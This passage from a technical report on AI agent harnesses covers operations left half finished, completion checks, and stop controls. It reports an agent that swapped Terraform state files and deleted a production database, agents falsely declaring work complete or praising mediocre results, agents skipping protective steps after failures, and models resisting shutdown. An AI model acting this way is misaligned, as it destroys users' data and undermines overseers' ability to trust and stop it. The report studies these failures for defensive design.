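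| Contract | Removes the trigger and the `mail` column | New | PostgreSQL completes both removals or neither, if they are in one transaction |

MySQL commits the new column and the trigger separately. An agent that stops between the two leaves a harmless empty column. But if the next agent starts copying without the trigger, customers may change their addresses in rows it has already copied, and the new column will contain the old addresses. The next agent has to confirm that the trigger exists before it copies anything.

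### A backfill that can stop anywhere

Copying old data into a new column is called a backfill. The agent's tool splits the 10 million rows into 1,000 batches of 10,000, in order of customer number, and stores a cursor in the database. The cursor is the number of the last customer whose address it has copied. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that customer numbers run from 1 to 10 million without gaps. After 417 batches the cursor is at 4,170,000, and the next batch goes like this:

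1. The tool opens a transaction and reads the cursor.
2. It copies `mail` into `email` for customers 4,170,001 to 4,180,000.
3. It sets the cursor to 4,180,000.
4. It commits the copied addresses and the new cursor together.

If the process dies before the commit, the database undoes the current batch of copied addresses and leaves the cursor at 4,170,000. The successor repeats that one batch, which is 0.1% of the work. This also works on MySQL, because the copying changes only data and doesn't trigger an automatic commit.

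Saving the cursor in a separate transaction would again allow a crash between an effect and its log entry. If the tool saved the cursor first and then crashed, the successor would skip 10,000 customers.

Small batches also keep the shop usable. If each batch takes two seconds and the tool pauses for one second between batches, the backfill of all 10 million rows takes 50 minutes, and a customer who changes an address in the current batch waits two seconds at most. A single statement for all the rows would take about 33 minutes at the same speed. Customers could wait that long to save a change, and a crash in the last minute would undo all the updates.

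The model can start the backfill and let ordinary code run the loop, since it has no reason to choose each batch itself. The copying then continues even if the model changes course.

GitLab uses this method for its own large tables and spreads such a rename over several releases. An older copy of GitLab's documentation describes one kind of conversion in which a trigger keeps both columns in sync and an administrator can calculate progress from stored batch records. GitLab also blocks later migrations that depend on an unfinished backfill. The error message quoted on its *Troubleshooting* page says that all later migrations are canceled because the backfill is still "active" and not "finished".

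The shop needs the same block before its switch-over. If the new code started running at batch 417, it would find no address for most customers. The harness should not install the new code until the backfill is marked finished and the count of differing rows is zero.

### The switch-over and the point of no return

The one-step rename breaks the shop until the last server has the new code. Expand and contract lets the long part of the work stop at any point without a customer noticing. Only the switch-over then needs close protection, and it might take ten minutes for 20 servers.

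The harm from a stalled switch-over depends on the trigger. If the trigger copied only from `mail` to `email`, a customer could change their address on a new server while the old servers kept sending receipts to the previous address. The harness would then have to finish the switch-over quickly, because returning to the old code would lose the changes made through the new code. If the trigger copies in both directions, the harness can either finish or put the old code back on every server, and the shop's data will be consistent either way.

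An operation that can safely stop midway still has to be finished or undone. If the backfill stops at batch 417 and everyone forgets it, the shop keeps a mostly empty column and a trigger that runs on every change, and a developer may later use `email` without realising that most of its values are missing. The operation record should therefore stay open until the contract phase is over or the agent has removed the new column. This isn't urgent, so the harness can wait until morning for a person to decide.

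Dropping the `mail` column is the point of no return. Before the drop, the agent can abandon the migration by restoring the old code and deleting the trigger and the new column. After the drop commits, any server still running the old code fails, and a rollback can't restore the column. In this example, the agent could rebuild the column from `email` with another long backfill. If the migration had shortened or merged the data, the original values would exist only in a backup.

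Prisma's *Expand-and-contract migrations* guide puts the removal of the old column in a separate, reviewable step, after nothing reads that column. An agent can do the earlier phases alone, but a person should approve the drop after the new code has run for a few days. The old column must already allow empty values at this stage, since the new code no longer fills it. On MySQL, the agent should remove the trigger before the column, because a trigger that refers to a missing column would make every change to the table fail.

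### Partly applied changes to infrastructure

Agents also change the servers, networks and databases that an application runs on, often with HashiCorp's tool Terraform. The user describes the desired setup in text files. The `plan` command lists the changes needed to reach it, and `apply` carries them out. Terraform keeps a state file that records which real resources belong to the setup.

No transaction covers all of a cloud provider's services, so if `apply` stops after creating a network and a database but before creating a server, the first two remain and may cost money. The usual way to recover is to make a new plan and create what is missing. As long as the state file lists the network and the database, the new plan contains only the server. If the file is missing or out of date, applying the new plan may create a second network and database.

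Two processes that write the state file at once could corrupt it. HashiCorp's *State Locking* explains that Terraform therefore locks the file during any operation that could change it, provided the storage system supports locks. In Norman's terms this is a lockout, since it keeps other processes out but does nothing to keep `apply` running. But if the process stops before releasing the lock, the lock remains and blocks the next attempt, much as a dirty marker would.

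A lock record in the British Ministry of Justice's *Workflow to Unlock Development Cluster Terraform State* lists the operation (an apply), the account and machine that started it, and the time. It doesn't show whether the process is still running or which resources it had already created.

The `force-unlock` command removes the lock but doesn't change the infrastructure, according to HashiCorp's *terraform force-unlock command*, so a half-applied plan is still half applied. The greater danger is that the first process may still be running. Suppose an agent starts an `apply`, and the harness stops waiting after ten minutes while the process continues. The agent tries again, finds the lock, removes it and starts a second `apply`. Both processes may create the same server, and the one that saves its state last may erase the other's entries. The shop would then pay for a server that doesn't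 appear in its state file.

HashiCorp requires the lock's unique ID for this command, to make sure the user removes the right lock. But the error message in the ministry's example includes the ID, so an agent can copy it. HashiCorp's *Recovering from State Disasters*, a page from its older documentation, advises against forcibly removing the lock until the user is completely certain what happened to the process. An agent usually can't be certain after a timeout, so the override should be left to a person or to code that can confirm the process has ended. The ministry's staff remove locks through a set workflow.

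### How a cancelled apply led to a deleted database

In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the database of his online course platform after an agent's `apply` stopped partway. He described the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (alexeyondata), and Fortune (2026) also reported it.

Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He added it to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude had advised him to keep the two separate. The rest happened within about an hour:

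1. Grigorev had moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing, and the agent's `apply` began to create all of it again.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the command. Terraform had already created some of them.
3. He asked the agent to find and delete only these duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets.
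4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent reported that it couldn't finish the deletion with AWS commands and would use `terraform destroy` instead. This seemed reasonable to Grigorev, since Terraform had created the duplicates.
6. The command deleted everything in the old state file, which was the real course platform, including its database and the automatic backups.

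The database held two and a half years of homework and other course data, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. AWS found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see in his account and restored the database from it 24 hours later.

The cancelled `apply` had left only some unwanted duplicates. The cleanup did the real damage because the agent based its compensating action on the old state file, which listed what had existed before the interrupted run. An abort should have removed only what that run had created, which was listed in the run's own state file.

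A state lock wouldn't have helped, because no second process was writing to the file. Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection and set up backups outside Terraform. He also now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. He blames himself for relying too much on the agent. His account covers a single evening, so it can't show how often such accidents happen.

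His manual review could have caught the mistake, but so could a simple check in the harness. Before the `apply`, the harness saves a list of all existing resources where the agent can't change it. If the operation aborts, the harness compares the proposed deletions with this list and blocks the command if any of them is on it. The course database would have been on the list, so the harness would have blocked the command that deleted it.

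## How can an agent be kept from quitting before the work is complete?

Ordinary code runs the loop in a backfill, so the backfill continues even if the model turns to something else. When the model chooses each step, the operation stops when the model stops requesting steps. Most harnesses end a run when the model writes a reply without a tool call. Such a reply doesn't show whether the work is complete, so an agent can leave an operation half finished without a crash, a timeout or an error.

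### How agents end early

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes this problem in coding agents given a broad request, such as building a copy of the company's own chat site. The work didn't fit into one context window (the amount of text a model can process at once), so it ran over several sessions. Each new session began with no memory of the one before.

Anthropic saw two patterns of failure. In the first, some agents tried to build the whole application at once and ran out of context midway, leaving a feature half built and undocumented. The agent in the next session had to guess what had happened and spent a lot of time getting the basic application working again. This happened even when the harness summarised the earlier conversation to free up space. In the second, which came later in a project, an agent would see that earlier sessions had made progress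 and declare the job done. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a third-party summary of the post, adds that agents often marked features as complete without testing them from start to finish.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrapped up early because it was approaching its context limit. The remedy was to clear the context and start a fresh agent with notes from the previous one. A separate Anthropic post on harness design says that Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, so the engineer who wrote the post removed the resets. A completion check designed around one model's weakness can also become unnecessary with the next release.

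There is less evidence of agents turning to another goal. The same post reports that models tend to lose coherence on long tasks as the context fills, which probably makes an agent more likely to start on a side problem and never return. All of these are engineers' observations of their own products.

### Keeping a list of what remains

Anthropic's 2025 harness divided the work between two agents. According to *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, another third-party summary, an "initializer" runs once. It writes a startup script, a progress file and a structured list of more than 200 features, and saves the starting version in Git. A coding agent then goes through the same cycle in every session:

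1. It reads the progress file and the Git history to find out where the last session stopped.
2. It picks one feature and builds it completely.
3. It tests the feature in an automated browser.
4. It commits the code and updates the feature's "passes" field.

The agent may edit only the list's "passes" field, so it shouldn't make the project look finished by deleting items. A session that ends early should leave at most one feature unfinished. But the agent fills in the "passes" field itself, so the list is only as reliable as the agent's testing.

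Anthropic's post on harness design reports that agents tended to praise their own work confidently even when it was plainly mediocre. The newer harness therefore gave the testing to a separate evaluator agent, which clicked through the running application as a user would. Before each stretch of work, the evaluator and the working agent agreed on what would count as done. One stretch had 27 criteria. The work failed if any of the evaluator's grades fell below a fixed threshold.

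The evaluator needed several rounds of tuning. Early versions found real problems but rated them as minor and approved the work. In one comparison, a single agent built a game editor whose games didn't respond to player input, while the full harness produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. The comparison covered only one pair of runs, and the full harness also included a planning agent, so the result doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed.

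### The Stop hook in Claude Code

A list tells the next agent what remains, but it doesn't keep the current one working. A completion check does, by refusing to let the run end. Claude Code offers one in the form of a hook, which is a command or other check that the user defines and Claude Code runs at a fixed point. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes how the Stop hook works:

- **When it fires:** Claude Code runs the hook whenever the main agent finishes responding, whether or not the task is done. It doesn't run the hook when the user interrupts the agent. An API error triggers a different hook, which can't keep the agent going.
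- **What it receives:** The input includes the agent's last message, a list of background tasks still running, and a flag called `stop_hook_active`. The flag is true if a Stop hook has already made the agent continue.
- **What it can return:** If the hook returns no decision, the agent stops. If it returns the decision "block", it must also give a reason.
- **What the model then sees:** The model receives the reason as an explanation of why it should continue, for example that two tests still fail.

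The hook can decide in several ways. A command hook runs a script. A prompt hook uses a model to judge from the hook's input, which contains little beyond the agent's own account. An agent hook starts a second agent that can read files and run commands, though Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* calls this type experimental and recommends scripts for production use.

A hook that always blocks would trap the agent in an endless loop. Anthropic's sample script avoids this by letting the agent stop whenever the flag is true. Claude Code also overrides the hook after eight blocks in a row and ends the turn with a warning. With a prompt hook, the model behind it can also end the loop by marking the condition as impossible to meet.

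These protections make sense for ordinary coding, but each can leave an operation with external effects in a partial state. The agent can leave after one reminder with the sample script, or on the ninth attempt with a stricter one. The cap doesn't stop every loop, because the count restarts whenever the model calls a tool, so an agent that makes one pointless lookup between attempts never reaches eight. If the script crashes, Claude Code lets the action proceed on most events unless the user has set the hook to block on failure.

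Claude Code also has a TaskCompleted hook, which runs when an agent marks an item on its task list as completed. In Anthropic's example, the hook's script runs the project's tests and, if any fail, blocks the item from being marked as completed, regardless of what the agent has written about the tests.

### A finish call that the harness can refuse

The following design is an illustration of a stronger check. A company's agent has to close the account of customer 2093, which takes three steps:

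1. Cancel the subscription. The agent can reactivate it later.
2. Pay out the remaining credit of 60 euros. This is the point of no return, because the company can't recall the money.
3. Delete the customer's profile. The company can't undo this, but it should succeed if the harness keeps trying.

The harness gives the agent two extra tools, `begin` and `finish`, and applies these rules:

1. The agent has to call `begin` before it can change anything. The harness then creates an operation record outside the model and copies the three steps into it from a template.
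2. The harness marks an entry as started before it sends the request. It closes the entry only when the service shows the required result.
3. To end the run, the agent calls `finish` and chooses commit, abort or handover. The harness treats a reply without a tool call as a `finish` call with no choice, and rejects it if anything has changed.
4. The harness accepts a commit if all three results are in place, and an abort if it finds the account as it was before. It accepts a handover once a named person has taken over the record.
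5. When it rejects a call, it lists the open entries and the ends that are still available.
6. After three rejections without progress, or after one hour, the harness stops calling the model and starts the handover itself.

A run might go like this:

| What the agent does | What the harness finds | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| Calls `begin` | Nothing has changed yet | Opens three entries |
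| Cancels the subscription | The billing service shows no further charges | Closes the first entry |
| Writes that the account is closed | The credit and the profile are still there | Rejects the ending and lists two open entries |
| Pays out the credit | The payment service confirms 60 euros | Closes the second entry and rules out an abort |
| Calls `finish` to commit | The profile still exists | Rejects the call and lists one open entry |
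| Deletes the profile | The profile is gone | Closes the third entry |
| Calls `finish` to commit | All three results are in place | Ends the operation |

If the payment service rejects the payout because the bank details are wrong, the agent can still abort by reactivating the subscription, or it can hand the operation to a colleague who asks the customer for new details. If the payout succeeds but a legal dispute prevents the company from deleting the profile, the agent can no longer abort and has to hand the operation to whoever handles the dispute.

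The template prevents an error that the `finish` call couldn't detect. If the agent wrote its own list of steps, it could leave out the payout, and the harness would accept a commit with the customer's 60 euros still on the account. For an operation without a template, the agent can propose the list, and a person or a separate agent can review it before the first effect. Anthropic's evaluator similarly agreed on the criteria before the other agent wrote any code.

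### What the check should read

The harness should query the services, because an agent can report success in good faith and still be wrong. Suppose the agent cancels a subscription and the tool returns "success", but the billing service has scheduled the cancellation for the end of next month, so the customer will be charged once more. A query for upcoming charges would find that payment, but a model judging the agent's last message would miss it. Similarly, agents in the LIMBO tests usually reported that the task was complete after creating a duplicate.

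The operation record isn't enough proof either. It shows what the harness found when it closed each entry, and somebody may have reactivated the subscription since. The harness should therefore check all three results again before it accepts a commit, and keep the operation open if any service doesn't answer.

### The case for letting agents quit

Refusing to let an agent end a run pressures it to act, which can do harm if the request is unclear or every available action is risky. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite approach in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* by giving agents an explicit option to quit.

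They used ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model simulates the tools. Its 144 scenarios cover tasks such as bank transfers, health records and door locks. The user's request is harmless but leaves out something important, and the simulator sets up conditions in which a careless agent is likely to fail. Bonagiri and colleagues ran 12 models with three sets of instructions:

- The baseline instructions didn't mention quitting.
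- The "simple quit" instructions told the agent that it could stop at any time.
- The "specified quit" instructions required it to stop if it couldn't rule out harm from any available action, or if it lacked the information to act safely. They also told it not to quit if a safe action or further lookups could resolve the doubt.

Another model, Qwen3-32B, scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. With the specified instructions, safety rose by 0.39 points on average and helpfulness fell by 0.03. The simple option raised safety by only 0.17. The results varied widely between models:

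| Model | Safety, baseline | Safety, specified quit | Helpfulness, baseline | Helpfulness, specified quit | Runs in which the agent quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.02 | 2.23 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 1.87 | 1.18 | 0.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.80 | 2.13 | 1.98 | 1.92 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 1% |

One example in the paper shows why permission alone had little effect. A user wants to send all his Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With the simple option, the agent noticed the ambiguity but still sent the money to the first address. With the specified instructions, it stopped and asked which address was right.

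The average loss of helpfulness was small partly because of the scoring. The judge model was instructed to give an agent 2 of 3 points for helpfulness if it correctly quit a risky task, even though the task was left undone. The loss also differed between the two groups of models, and was about 0.10 for the six proprietary models, which quit more often. A single judge model gave all the scores, and it was also one of the models under test.

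All the scenarios were deliberately risky, so the quit rates don't measure how often these agents would abandon routine work. The models are from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5, one of the newest, was already the safest without the option to quit and gained less from it than Claude 4 Sonnet or GPT-4o did, so the benefit may be smaller for current models.

### When the agent finds a less protected route

An agent that can't quit may also finish the task in a less safe way. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks that included a protective step, such as backing up a file before editing it or checking access before querying a database. When that step failed, some agents retried it or found an equivalent, but others went ahead without the protection.

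Most of the agents that dropped a protection after a failure still completed the task, so a check of the final result would have passed them. A clear message that the protection was missing didn't reliably stop them. Some agents skipped the protections even when every tool worked, so failures don't explain all of the unsafe runs.

Ma and colleagues then put a gate outside the model that blocked each sensitive action until its protection was in place. They observed no unprotected actions with the gate, as expected of one that covers every route. Blocking alone left some legitimate tasks unfinished. When the gate also told the agent which alternatives were acceptable, some models completed more tasks with the protections intact, while others gained little.

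The account closure needs the same safeguard. Suppose the company has to send customers a copy of their data before it deletes their profile. If the export tool fails and the harness keeps rejecting the `finish` call, the agent may delete the profile anyway. The record would then contain all three results, and the harness would accept the commit even though the customer never received the data. The export therefore needs its own entry in the record, and the harness needs an interlock that blocks the deletion until the copy has been sent.

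The rejection message should also name the acceptable ways forward, including abort and handover. Ma and colleagues count stopping as the correct result when no safe route remains. They didn't test a harness that prevents agents from ending a run, so it's unknown whether this makes agents more likely to drop protections.

### Quitting before and after the first effect

In the Bitcoin example, the agent had only read a note when it quit. Nothing outside its memory had changed, so the user lost no more than the time it took to answer a question. But if the account-closing agent quits after paying out the 60 euros, the company still holds the profile of a customer who asked it to delete everything, and perhaps nobody knows.

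Bonagiri and colleagues' quit option ends the task immediately, whether or not the agent has already changed something. They report how often agents quit, but not how many had already made changes by then. Their results support giving agents an easy way to quit when they have doubts before acting, but provide little evidence about agents that quit in the middle of an operation.

The harness can offer a different exit at each stage:

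| When the agent wants to quit | What the harness should allow |
|---|---|
| Before the first external effect | An immediate end, with nothing to undo |
| Between the first effect and the point of no return | Abort or handover |
| After the point of no return | Completion or handover |

The agent can request a handover at any stage, so the lock-in never forces it to take another risky step. If it has cancelled the subscription and then notices signs that the request came from an impostor, it can stop at once, and the harness keeps the operation open until a person accepts the handover. Stops ordered by a person raise further problems, because the person may want the agent to halt before anyone has taken over.

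The harness can also encourage the agent to raise its doubts early. It can require the agent to finish its lookups, such as confirming the customer's identity and checking the bank details, before the first effect. It can then present instructions like those of Bonagiri and colleagues when the agent calls `begin`, the last point at which the agent can quit without leaving the operation half finished.

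The main drawback is the demand on people's time. An agent that asks for help as often as Claude 4 Sonnet quit in ToolEmu would leave somebody with most of the work, although routine tasks should raise fewer doubts. The rule follows from the definition of a partial state, but neither study tested it. A direct test would offer agents the quit option at every step of an operation and compare what they left behind each time they quit.

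## What should happen when a person stops or redirects the agent midway?

A lock-in keeps an operation open until it reaches a permitted end, but human oversight requires that a person be able to interrupt the agent at any moment. These requirements conflict when somebody stops the agent between two steps. For example, an agent might be paying a firm's four partners 2,000 euros each as their share of the year's profit, under a partnership agreement that requires equal payments. If the bookkeeper cancels the run after the second payment, two partners are left unpaid.

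A strict lock-in would make the harness ignore the user's stop command for a few more seconds, because stopping now would break the rule that ties the payments together. She may not know that two payments are missing. But she may have pressed stop because the amount is wrong, and then every further payment adds to the error. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) favors oversight and calls for people to be able to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and for the agent to be unable to tamper with the controls.

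### Binding the operation instead of the agent

These positions are compatible if the program that has to stop doesn't also have to repair the result. The harness can stop the agent but keep the lock-in on the operation. When the bookkeeper presses the button, the harness makes no more model calls and refuses new payments from the agent. The operation record stays open and lists two payments as made and two as missing. Separate code or a person then completes or reverses the operation.

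The Singapore Consensus assigns developers to build the stop mechanism outside the agent's reasoning loop, and makes whoever controls the environment responsible for reverting the agent's effects when necessary. In tests, some models have resisted shutdown to complete a task, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) classes some responses to shutdown requests as non-compliant. A lock-in should therefore not rely on a model's persistence in finishing a task.

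If fixed code still sends the third and fourth payments after the stop, the bookkeeper has halted the model but not the payments, which were probably what she cared about. The harness should therefore get her approval before continuing the operation. It can clean up without her approval where nobody outside would notice, for example by rolling back an open database transaction or discarding staged emails. A partner would notice money being taken back, so she should decide that too, unless the firm has set a default.

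A few operations can't wait for an answer. During a switch to new server software, for instance, every minute of delay may put more customer data in the wrong column. The template for such an operation should specify what the harness will do on its own after a stop and for how long, and the user should see this before the first step.

### Killing, cancelling and pausing

Most systems offer more than one kind of stop. On Linux and similar operating systems, a process that receives the termination signal SIGTERM can clean up before ending, or ignore the signal. SIGKILL ends the process before it can react. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines, normally sends SIGTERM first, waits for a grace period (30 seconds by default), and then kills whatever is still running.

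Thirty seconds is enough to save the operation record, but perhaps not to reverse two payments at a slow bank. If the agent's own process runs the reversals, the kill can interrupt them and leave a new partial state. It is safer to use the grace period to save the record and have another process run the reversals.

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes stops by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop cuts power to the moving parts immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings it to a controlled halt but leaves the power on. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. A heavy wheel may coast longer without power than under powered braking, so cutting the power first isn't always the quickest way to stop.

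Temporal, the system for long workflows, offers similar choices:

| Type of stop | Operating system | Machinery | Temporal | Can the program clean up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | SIGKILL | Category 0 | Terminate | No |
| Controlled | SIGTERM, then SIGKILL if needed | Category 1 | Cancel | Yes |
| Held in place | SIGSTOP, which suspends the process | Category 2 | Pause | Not needed yet |

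The equivalents are rough, but the difference between the first two rows matters for sagas. According to Temporal's *Cancellation and termination*, a cancelled workflow receives the request and can undo its earlier steps before it closes. A terminated workflow never receives the request, so none of its compensations run. *Difference between Cancel and Terminate*, a discussion on Temporal's forum, adds that the cleanup after a cancellation may take a long time.

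A cancellation request can fail to reach a running step. Temporal delivers the request only when the step sends a heartbeat, a regular signal that it is still working, so a step that sends none runs to its end. Developers also have to write the compensations, which undo completed steps, because Temporal only delivers the request.

Temporal's *Cancellation* recommends termination only for a workflow that is stuck and can't be cancelled normally. Termination serves the same purpose as the forced shutdown on Norman's soft power key. It doesn't have to leave the operation abandoned, because Temporal keeps the workflow's history, including who stopped it and why. A person or a second workflow can use that history to run the missing compensations.

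Cancelling a call to an outside service gives even less certainty. In MCP, the server can ignore a request to cancel an ordinary call, just as it can with a task, and cancelling doesn't undo anything. A2A, a protocol through which agents give each other tasks, has the same limit. *Airlock* (2026), which compares the stop controls of several agent systems, quotes A2A's warning that successful cancellation "is not guaranteed". The paper finds that most ways of stopping work under way require whatever is doing the work to cooperate, and that only killing a process forces it to stop.

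### What each stop leaves of the four payments

Suppose the firm's payment service lets it withdraw a payment free of charge for 30 minutes. After that, only the partner can send the money back. The bookkeeper cancels in the first minute.

| Response | Partners paid | Money sent | What is left to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant kill | 2 | 4,000 euros | Somebody has to notice the gap and close it |
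| Bounded finish | 4 | 8,000 euros | Nothing, if the payments were correct |
| Rollback | None | 0 euros | Nothing, if both withdrawals succeed |
| Stop and ask | 2 for now | 4,000 euros for now | The bookkeeper chooses how to close the operation |

Killing the agent instantly is the fastest way to obey her, but it leaves the unequal payments in place. If the operation record survives and the harness assigns it to somebody, a documented handover is still possible. Without a record, the two unpaid partners may be the first to notice the missed payments.

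A bounded finish gives fixed code a limited time, say 60 seconds, to send the other two payments. It needs a limit because the fourth partner's bank might be offline for hours. When the time is up, the harness hands over any unsent payments. This works well if the bookkeeper only wanted to stop an agent that seemed stuck. But if each partner should have received 1,500 euros, finishing raises the total overpayment from 1,000 to 2,000 euros.

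A rollback is safer than finishing when the amount is wrong, but it can also stall. If the first withdrawal succeeds and the second fails, one partner has 2,000 euros and the other three have nothing. A person then has to take over from the harness, as happens when an attempt to finish runs out of time.

The best response depends on why she pressed the button, and the harness doesn't have that information. It should stop the agent first, then show her that two of four payments have gone out. She can withdraw them, send the rest, or assign the problem to a colleague. She may also walk away without answering, so the firm needs a default that takes effect before the 30 minutes run out. Withdrawing both payments is the better default here, because the firm can still pay all four partners tomorrow, but by then it may not be able to recover money it has already sent.

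### Effects that land after the stop

This comparison assumes that nothing moved after the bookkeeper pressed the button. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested that assumption on six open-source agent frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The test programs were small and used no model, so the results depended only on the framework. Each program recorded when its effects took place relative to a pause, cancellation or timeout.

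By Khan's standard, a cancelled run should have no further effects once the caller has seen the cancellation. None of the six frameworks met standards like this one with all of its stop controls. For example, a tool running in a separate thread could finish after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Timeouts had similar problems, although one framework avoided them by not allowing timeouts on tools it couldn't cancel.

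Actions could also run while an agent was paused for approval. Five of the frameworks let a person approve an action before it runs. In all five, when a program started two actions side by side and one needed approval, the other could run during the pause. Live models triggered this problem in 215 of 1,200 runs. On ordinary customer service tasks, though, the models sent their changes one at a time, so the problem didn't appear. The 215 runs are good evidence that it can happen, but they don't measure how often it happens in everyday work.

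*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) found a fault in how one mode of its own harness handles interruptions. When a user pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command, the harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and completed its side effect in all three trials. An agent that relies on such a report may repeat the command. The harness should instead report to the model whether a step never started or started without finishing. It should also close any open approval requests, because a late click on "Allow" can still run the step.

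If the harness sent the third payment just before the bookkeeper pressed stop, stopping the agent cannot recall it. The harness should wait for the reply and display "stopping" until it can confirm whether two or three partners have been paid. Killing the process immediately would avoid a short delay, but the outcome would be unknown because nothing would be left running to receive the reply.

Khan's remedy is to route every external effect through a gate outside the framework. After a cancellation, the gate rejects any further effects from that run. It blocked every violation in the tests and added about a millisecond per change. It works only if the agent can't bypass it, and it doesn't undo effects that have already passed through.

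A gate that blocks everything from the cancelled run would also block rollback steps such as withdrawing a payment, because the withdrawal is a new external effect. The recovery code therefore needs its own permission, limited to closing this one operation.

A stop may also miss work that the agent has started elsewhere. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that an agent may have delegated a task to another agent, scheduled an action for later or launched a program that runs independently. The paper's proposed shutdown controller uses stored records to find this work, then cancels it, disables the schedules and revokes access. If the agent has set up a task that starts when the agent's regular signal stops, the controller has to disable that task before it stops the agent.

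### What the law means by a safe state

Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act addresses part of this problem. People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". High-risk systems include some tools for hiring and credit scoring, but probably not the agent that pays the four partners. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

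In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding stop requirements, and none fully explains how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve or when the system may run again. He also notes that stop provisions rarely specify what counts as a safe state or who may stop the system.

Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop. An escalator needs only a simple stop, a process plant has to shut down in sequence, and a railway has to coordinate the stop across a network. With AI agents, control is divided among many parties, so a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Stopping the four payments involves both sequence and divided control, because their order matters and the bank may still be processing one after the firm has stopped its agent.

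A multistep operation can workably be defined as safe when it has reached any of the three permitted ends. Full completion and full reversal may take minutes or hours, so usually only the third is possible right after a stop, in which the system halts, the record shows what has happened, and a named person is responsible for the rest. It is unclear whether a court would accept a half-paid distribution as safe on those terms, and the answer may depend on how much harm the delay causes.

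### Changing the task instead of cancelling it

People often want to correct an agent instead of stopping it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six options between allowing and denying an action: pausing the agent, referring the decision to a person, narrowing the agent's permissions, modifying the action, deferring it until some condition holds, or rolling back an effect. For example, a bookkeeper who notices that an agent is paying the wrong amount wants to modify the action, but two payments have already gone out at the old amount.

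Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested how agents cope with corrections while they use websites. They rewrote 165 tasks so that the first request was incomplete, wrong or too restrictive, and a later message put it right. By default, the message arrived 60% of the way through the run. An addition supplied a missing detail, a revision corrected a mistake, and a retraction removed an unnecessary condition. The table gives the share of tasks that each model completed after the message:

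| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 37% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 26% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 26% | 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% | 18% | 19% |

A change of plan can leave an operation only partly updated. In one failure, an agent was comparing walking and driving times on a map site when the user changed the starting point. The agent acknowledged the message but left the old address in the form, so its final answer described the wrong route. In a payment task, the same mistake would leave the old amount in the payment request after the user had changed it.

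The low rates don't show that interruptions caused most of the failures, because Zou and colleagues had no comparison run in which the agent received the full, correct request at the start. Some tasks may have been too hard regardless. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The messages never cancelled the task or made earlier progress invalid, so the test provides little evidence about how well agents undo their own work.

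### How much of the old work can stay?

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) studied corrections that contradict a step the agent has already taken. They sort actions into four classes (idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible), much as Waghmare and Sufi rated MCP tools. "Idempotent" here describes an action that changes nothing outside the agent, such as reading a file. If a correction conflicts with an irreversible action, the agent can no longer fully meet the new request.

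From these classes they calculate a reversibility ratio for each task:

ρ = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) / all available tools

A task with a lower ratio, ρ, should be harder to change midway. In a run of n actions, at least (1 − ρ) × n are expected to cause an unavoidable loss if a correction conflicts with them. For example, if the ratio is 0.75 and the run has 12 actions, that is at least three actions.

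This estimate assumes the agent uses all its tools about equally often, but with the same set of tools an agent might make 11 lookups and one payment, or 12 payments. The ratio also treats a tool's class as fixed, even though each of the firm's payments becomes harder to undo after 30 minutes. Midway through an operation, a count of the steps already taken, with their current deadlines, would be a better guide.

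Zhai and colleagues' method for absorbing a correction looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible step that conflicts with it. It keeps everything before that step, undoes what it can from there on, and makes a new plan for the rest. They tested this with DeepSeek-V3 in simulated event planning, travel and publishing tasks. A model scored the results from 1 to 5:

| Reversibility ratio | Agent knew the change from the start | Undo from the first conflict | Undo everything and restart | Continue without undoing |
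|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.89 | 3.70 | 3.93 | 3.70 |
| 0.75 | 3.83 | 3.06 | 3.07 | 2.78 |
| 0.50 | 3.52 | 2.84 | 2.80 | 2.96 |
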